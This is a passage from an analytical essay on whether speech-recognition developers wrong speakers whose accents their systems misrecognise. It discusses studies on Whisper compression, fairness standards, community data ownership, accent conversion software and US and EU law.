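If all four premises are true, the developer wrongs those speakers by leaving the gap as it is. The duty premise is easy to overlook, but facts about error rates and budgets can't support a moral conclusion without it.

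### How much depends on "no technical barrier"

The avoidability premise depends on the reachable-accuracy reading, because nobody could prevent the errors if no recogniser could transcribe the accent well. It also requires some limit on the cost of preventing them, though that cost can be higher than for other accents. We expect a public building to have a ramp even though a ramp costs more than a step.

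The equal-data reading isn't necessary. In the Irish experiment, Ulster needed almost three times as much training speech as Munster to reach about the same error rate. If an English accent were similar, a developer could record more of it. The one-model reading matters mainly for cost, since a company could instead run a separate recogniser for each accent. The control premise is about who makes the decisions, so it doesn't depend on any of the four readings.

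The argument therefore holds even if some accents are inherently harder to recognise. Suppose one accent has an error rate 10 percentage points above the rest, and the best possible recogniser would still leave a gap of 2 points. The developer isn't to blame for those 2 points, but is responsible for as much of the other 8 as it could remove at a reasonable cost. A developer who knows about the remaining gap also has some obligations, such as telling customers about it and advising them not to score job interviews from the transcripts.

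A developer can be excused for an accent gap only if most of it is inherent or too expensive to close, so showing that the accent is slightly harder than others is not enough. There is little evidence that native accents meet this condition. For second-language speakers, the inherent part may be larger, and the developer may be responsible for less of the gap.

### Harm or a missing benefit?

Misrecognition wastes people's time and upsets many of them, but whether it always harms them is debatable. Someone whose speech a dictation app misrecognizes can still type, and is no worse off than before the app existed. The developer has benefited other people but not this person. Many philosophers think the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to benefit them, so the duty premise is less secure in such cases.

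The case for calling an accent gap the developer's failure is stronger when people can't avoid the recogniser. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies, cites research in which commercial recognisers transcribed second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews. It also cites work on medical dictation, where errors can include wrong drug names and doses. A job applicant with a garbled transcript may be worse off than if the employer had never bought a recogniser.

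Products that start out optional can also become hard to avoid. When a bank replaces its telephone staff with a voice system, callers whose speech the system doesn't recognize lose a service they used to have. An employee who can't use dictation software may fall behind colleagues who can, despite typing as fast as before.

### Misrecognition as disrespect

Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that the wrong goes beyond lost time and opportunities. Every recogniser discriminates in the neutral sense of sorting sounds into words, but discrimination in the harmful sense means treating some people as less worthy than others. In their view, a recogniser discriminates in the harmful sense when it keeps failing on certain dialects, as in their example of 95% accuracy for standard dialects and 70% for African American English. Such a gap, if systematic and persistent,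 signals that some voices matter less, even if nobody intended this.

They also borrow the philosopher Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice, in which a decision builds on an earlier wrong and adds to it. Teachers and employers have long treated African American English as bad English. A recogniser that fails on this dialect adds a new disadvantage, which speakers can't easily escape by changing how they talk.

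Two developers could have recognisers with the same accent gap, even though one never tested the accent and the other recorded thousands of hours of it, tried several designs, published the error rates and still couldn't close the gap. The gap is systematic and persistent in both cases, but only the developer who never tested seems to have shown disrespect. So the size and persistence of a gap can't establish disrespect unless we also know the reasons for it. Choi and Choi come close to saying this when they say the disrespect lies in collecting mostly standard speech, hiding unequal performance and leaving speakers to adapt. But then the charge of disrespect depends on the avoidability and control premises, so it won't persuade someone who rejects them. It does help explain why neglect can wrong people even when each error is trivial.

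Past injustice can make an accent gap worse, but a gap can be wrong without it. In Fair-Speech, Whisper-large-v3 was almost as inaccurate for white Americans as for Black Americans. Compounding past injustice is a reason to think the errors are worse for the Black speakers. This fits the experiment by Wenzel and colleagues, in which the same scripted errors affected Black participants more. But a white applicant with a garbled interview transcript also has a complaint.

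*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes recognition as respect, which requires that differences not undermine people's equal standing, from recognition as esteem, which affirms those differences as valuable. When Whisper changes a Southerner's "growed" to "grew", the speaker gets a usable transcript, which meets the demand for respect but not for esteem. Choi and Choi seem to ask for both when they call for "linguistic pluralism". Respect is easier to require of every developer. Whether a transcript should keep the dialect depends on its purpose. A court needs the speaker's actual words, while somebody dictating a job application may prefer standard grammar.

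### Counting the lost time

Choi and Choi call the extra time that some speakers spend on corrections "temporal taxation". They estimate that noticing and repairing an error takes 10 to 15 seconds, which could add two or three minutes to a five-minute customer service call for a speaker of African American English. A professional with 20 voice interactions a day might lose 30 to 45 minutes, or more than 180 hours a year.

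These figures are estimates, and they are only loosely consistent with each other. Over 250 working days, 30 minutes a day comes to 125 hours, so the yearly figure is reachable only at the upper end of the range. Two or three minutes per call allows about 12 repairs. But if the caller talks for half of the call at 150 words a minute, a gap of 16 percentage points, as in the study by Koenecke and colleagues, would produce 60 extra errors. The estimate is plausible only if callers leave most errors uncorrected.

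Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, turn the idea into a formula:

correction time per minute of speech = WER × seconds per error × words spoken per minute

If each error takes five seconds to correct, Black speakers in Fair-Speech would spend 30 seconds more per minute of speech correcting Whisper-large-v3's errors than Asian speakers would. This estimate makes error rates easier to picture, but it only multiplies the word error rate by speaking rate and correction time, so it leaves out the burdens that Choi and Choi say accuracy figures miss. In one of their examples, two people both order a pizza by voice, but one takes 30 seconds and the other takes three minutes. To measure that difference, researchers would have to time people doing real tasks.

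### What is a reasonable cost?

A developer may object that small groups cost more per speaker to serve, because recording and transcribing 100 hours of speech costs about the same whether an accent has a million speakers or a thousand. The formula for correction time helps show when this objection is convincing.

Suppose a company spends $100,000 on recordings, transcripts and retraining, which lowers the error rate for one accent by 5 percentage points. If a speaker with that accent dictates 150 words a minute and takes five seconds to correct each error, they save 37.5 seconds per minute of dictation. Someone who dictates for ten minutes a week saves about 5.4 hours a year.

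| Users with the accent | Cost per user | Cost per hour saved in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 | $0.18 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $18 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $185 |

The figures are invented, but the objection is generally strong for an accent with 100 users and very weak for one with 100,000. Scottish English, Indian English and African American English all have millions of speakers. How much it is reasonable to spend also depends on the use, because a hospital should spend more to prevent a wrong dose than a music app should to prevent a wrong song.

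A company that neglects an accent because it wants "the premium market", in the Apple supervisor's words, is making a decision about revenue, so it also can't justify that neglect by the cost of serving the accent's speakers.

### Is bias a data problem?

New recordings may not be the cheapest remedy for an accent gap. In *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that design choices can increase or reduce the harm caused by bias in a model's training data. Rebalancing the data is expensive, and developers must know in advance which characteristics matter and have labels for them. Hooker also argues that calling bias a data problem lets the people who design and train a model treat its failures as somebody else's fault.

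Compression experiments test this because they change a trained model without changing the speech it learned from. Companies compress recognisers to run them cheaply or on small devices. Pruning removes some of a model's parameters, and quantisation stores the parameters less precisely.

When Ginjala and colleagues pruned half of the parameters in most of Whisper-large-v3's layers, the error rate rose by 7.9 percentage points for Black speakers and by only 0.4 for Asian speakers. The difference in correction time more than doubled, from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. Differences in background noise did not explain the gap between ethnic groups. The method used 128 recordings of audiobook readers to decide which parameters to remove, so even this design choice involved some data. A more varied set might have done less damage.

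Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, show how a developer could miss such damage. They connected Whisper's encoder to an LLM, removed the top two of the encoder's 32 layers, and retrained the connector between the encoder and the LLM. The overall error rate on Fair-Speech fell from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. They tested the significance of these changes by resampling recordings instead of speakers, which can make a small change look more certain than it is. The damage from deeper pruning is much clearer. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 points.

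Some better choices take developers little effort. Ginjala and colleagues compared two ways of storing Whisper's parameters in four bits each. With the smallest Whisper model, one method significantly increased the rate of runaway transcripts, which loop or become far too long, for seven of 62 African accents, while the other did so for only one. For Yoruba speakers of English, the first method raised the rate from 1.2% to 6.3%. A developer could test both methods and pick the safer one without recording anybody.

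These results support Hooker's claim that design matters, but they don't show that compression always hurts minorities. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, narrowed the gaps between groups in 21 of 27 comparisons. With large-v3, four-bit storage did little damage to accuracy for any accent in Common Voice. Since the effect is hard to predict, a developer has to test each compressed model separately for each group. Testing also takes labelled speech, but far less than training does. When group labels are missing, developers can use rough substitutes, as Amazon did with ZIP codes and Google with a dialect classifier.

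Design has limits too. No compression method will teach a recogniser an accent it has hardly ever processed, and adding speech led to large improvements in the training experiments. But the developer usually chooses the training speech as well, so poor data excuses an accent gap only if the developer had no reasonable way to get better data.

### Inherited data and other people's decisions

In *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*, an interview study, one developer admits to using biased data sets and offers the excuse that "we're using the data we can get". Some of the developers and entrepreneurs interviewed argued that they had no obligation to correct the bias because they had not intended it.

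Good intentions affect how much blame a developer deserves, but not whether it has an obligation to address an accent gap. A restaurant that unknowingly buys contaminated food has to stop serving it once it finds out. After a decade of published audits, a large speech company can hardly say it didn't know about accent gaps.

In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue that the term "low-resource language" hides how governments and institutions created data shortages, for example by imposing English on colonies and neglecting local languages. Like Markl and McNulty, they treat a developer's choices of data and benchmarks as a form of language policy.

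This history explains why archives contain less speech from some communities. Today's developers are responsible for how they respond to that shortage, not for the shortage itself. A university team that trains a model on free recordings has a much better excuse for an accent gap than a company that can pay for thousands of hours of new speech. The team should still say which accents it tested.

Developers can also blame the buyer. A bank, for example, decides to put a recogniser on its telephone line, and knows its callers better than the software company does. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this difficulty of assigning responsibility the problem of "many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies it to machine learning, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

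The control premise suggests a rough division of responsibility for speech recognition. The developer controls the training and can test the system, so it should include many accents in both and publish the test results. The buyer decides where people encounter the system, so a bank, for example, should check the error rates for its callers' accents and let callers reach a human. A company that downloads Whisper and prunes it is responsible for any damage the pruning causes.

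Buyers can meet their responsibilities only if developers tell them enough. *Can AI developers avoid bias in public health applications?* notes that people who adapt an existing algorithm may not know how its original developer designed it or on whom they tested it, and raises the question of who should answer for those earlier choices. If the original developer hides poor results for an accent, it seems fair to hold them responsible for what follows. A buyer who never asked is partly responsible too, but blaming the buyer doesn't automatically reduce the developer's responsibility, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount.

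### Three standards of fairness

So far the argument has assumed that a smaller gap is better. But a developer could also close a gap by making recognition worse for everyone else. Take two invented systems and two accents with equal numbers of speakers:

| | Error rate for accent A | Error rate for accent B |
|---|---|---|
| System X | 3% | 9% |
| System Y | 10% | 10% |

*Equal error* favours system Y, although Y is worse for both groups. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, because equality increases but nobody is better off. Someone might reply that equality is valuable in itself, or that it stops speakers of A from gaining an advantage over speakers of B in, say, a job interview. This gives some reason to care about the gap, but it is hard to see why speakers of B should want more errors in their own transcripts.

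*A minimum accuracy for all* requires each group's error rate to be low enough for the intended use. If the limit is 10%, both systems pass, and the standard gives no basis for choosing between them. If it is 5%, both fail and the developer should release neither for that use. This standard doesn't reward levelling down, but it allows any inequality above the minimum, and somebody has to set the limit.

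*Priority to the worst served* favours system X, because its highest error rate is 9% rather than 10%. Applied strictly, however, this standard can mean large losses for one group in exchange for tiny gains for another. Suppose an improved system Y gets 8.9% of words wrong for both accents. Choosing it over system X would improve accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for speakers of B and reduce it by 5.9 for speakers of A. Weighting errors for the worse-served group three times as heavily avoids this result. System X then scores 3 + 3 × 9 = 30, which is lower, and so better, than the improved Y's 8.9 + 3 × 8.9 = 35.6.

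Levelling down also happens in practice. In the Dutch experiments by Patel and colleagues, a small version of Whisper got 54.1% of words wrong in telephone conversations between standard adult speakers. For children, teenagers, older adults and second-language speakers talking to a machine, the average was 55.7%. The gap was only 1.6 points, so the system looked almost perfectly fair. After fine-tuning on Dutch speech, the error rates fell to 22.7% and 48.6%. Recognition improved for four of the five other groups and barely changed for the fifth, but the gap grew to 25.9 points. The two kinds of recording weren't equally hard, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the speakers alone.

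The ratio between two groups' error rates can also fall while recognition gets worse for both. When Kolluri and colleagues removed eight encoder layers, the error rate almost doubled for both Black and Asian speakers, but the ratio between the two groups fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92.

According to Herron and colleagues, researchers nevertheless usually call a recogniser fair if the gap in error between groups is statistically negligible. This creates a second problem, because a small test rarely finds a significant gap. A developer who tests five speakers per accent is more likely to pass than one who tests 50.

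The standards also differ in how much they depend on the claim that no accent is inherently harder. If accent B has a higher irreducible error than accent A, and recognition of A is already as good as possible, developers can equalise error only by making recognition of A worse. A minimum accuracy standard requires only that the accuracy the use demands is achievable. Priority to the worst served doesn't assume that accents are equally hard or that a particular accuracy is achievable, because developers need only do the best they can for the group with the most errors.

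The most defensible approach is probably to set a minimum accuracy for each use, then give extra weight to the worst-served group when choosing among the systems that pass. Kolluri and colleagues similarly recommend making the error rate of the worst-served group an explicit criterion for releasing a compressed model. The gap between groups is still worth publishing, because if one group has three times as many errors as another, somebody should find out why.

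### Recording communities that distrust the recorder

A developer who accepts responsibility for an accent gap may decide to record more people with that accent. But the people recognisers serve worst can have good reasons to refuse. A voice recording can identify the speaker, and better recognition makes phone calls easier to monitor as well as to caption. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* (2021) lists risks of collecting demographic data, including expanded surveillance and use of the data beyond what people agreed to, but also risks of not using it, including hidden discrimination.

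Well-meant data collection can go badly wrong, as an example from face recognition shows. Prospect recounts the allegation that Google sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in American cities and give them $5 gift cards in return. More varied photographs could make face recognition fairer, but people who badly need $5 are in a poor position to refuse.

Choi and Choi argue that companies also owe something in return. They consider it a form of extraction when a company uses recordings of African American English to make its recogniser more robust and speakers of standard English benefit most. The objection is strongest when the company promised its contributors better recognition. If the company paid them fairly and told them what to expect, it is less clear that they were exploited, though leaving the gap may still be wrong.

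If most speakers of an accent don't want a company to record them, the company isn't to blame for the part of the accent gap that only their recordings could close. It can still improve the system's design, publish the error rates and offer alternatives to speech. But communities rarely agree about being recorded. Some speakers may want better captions while their neighbours worry about the police, and no single organisation can consent for all of them.

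One response is to let a community institution hold the recordings. In the project that collected 600 hours of African American English, Howard University owns the data and controls the licences, while Google can use the recordings to improve its products. Howard planned to share the recordings first with other historically Black colleges and universities. Controlling the licences lets a Black institution refuse uses it objects to, which individual consent forms do not.

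Ownership alone doesn't guarantee that recognition improves for the people who contributed. A licence could require this, for example by making the company publish its error rate on African American English every year. A university may also have different interests from the speakers it records, so the speakers need a say too. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed papers on African American English and found no machine-learning work that let communities define fairness or lead an audit.

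### Changing the speaker's accent

Some companies sell software that changes the speaker's accent instead of the recogniser. The American company Sanas, for example, makes a program that alters call-centre workers' accents while they talk. In 2025 the call-centre company Teleperformance began using it to help customers understand workers in India, but a developer could also use such software to alter speech before it reaches a recogniser.

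Accent conversion doesn't avoid the technical problem. Before the software can produce a standard "pen", it has to determine that the speaker said "pen" and not "pin". If it gets this wrong, the recogniser receives a clear "pin", and nothing in the audio reveals the mistake. Lin and colleagues point out that speech carries words, accent and identity in the same signal, so removing one can damage the others. Training the converter also requires speech in the original accent, which the developer could have used to train the recogniser. A converter that works well is evidence that the recogniser could have handled the accent too.

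The ethical problem depends on who decides to use the software. A worker who turns it on to avoid abuse from callers may be glad of it. An employer who makes it compulsory tells workers that their own voices are not good enough for the job, which is close to what Choi and Choi mean by disrespect. The same operation is less troubling inside a recogniser because nobody hears the result. Sun and colleagues' method, for example, moves a network's internal vectors towards those for standard speech without changing the speaker's voice.

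### What the law requires

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or national origin. It doesn't mention accents, but courts treat accent as closely linked to national origin. *Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989) concerned a Filipino man whom the city refused to hire as a clerk because of his accent, although he had the highest score on the written test. The appeals court ruled for the city because the job involved talking to the public, but said that an employer may reject someone for an accent only if it materially interferes with the work. A speech recogniser's errors are poor evidence of such interference, since customers may understand the applicant even when the recogniser doesn't.

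An applicant could also bring a disparate impact claim, arguing that an interview system screens out people of some national origins without a business need, even if nobody intended it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order didn't change the statute, and applicants can still sue. The developer may be liable as well as the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applications, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the supplier could be sued as the employers' agent.

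Choi and Choi also point to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, and propose that regulators measure the time and effort that different groups need to get the same result. The city's audits compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity but not by accent, so a tool could pass while misrecognising the speech of most applicants from one country. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whose speech differs because of a disability, but an ordinary accent isn't a disability.

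Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", taking into account who the system will be used on and where. Recruitment and the scoring of students are high-risk uses, but ordinary dictation is not. The act doesn't name accents or set a maximum error rate, but a company that sells interview software in Ireland would find it hard to defend a training set without Irish speakers. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such uses until as late as December 2027.
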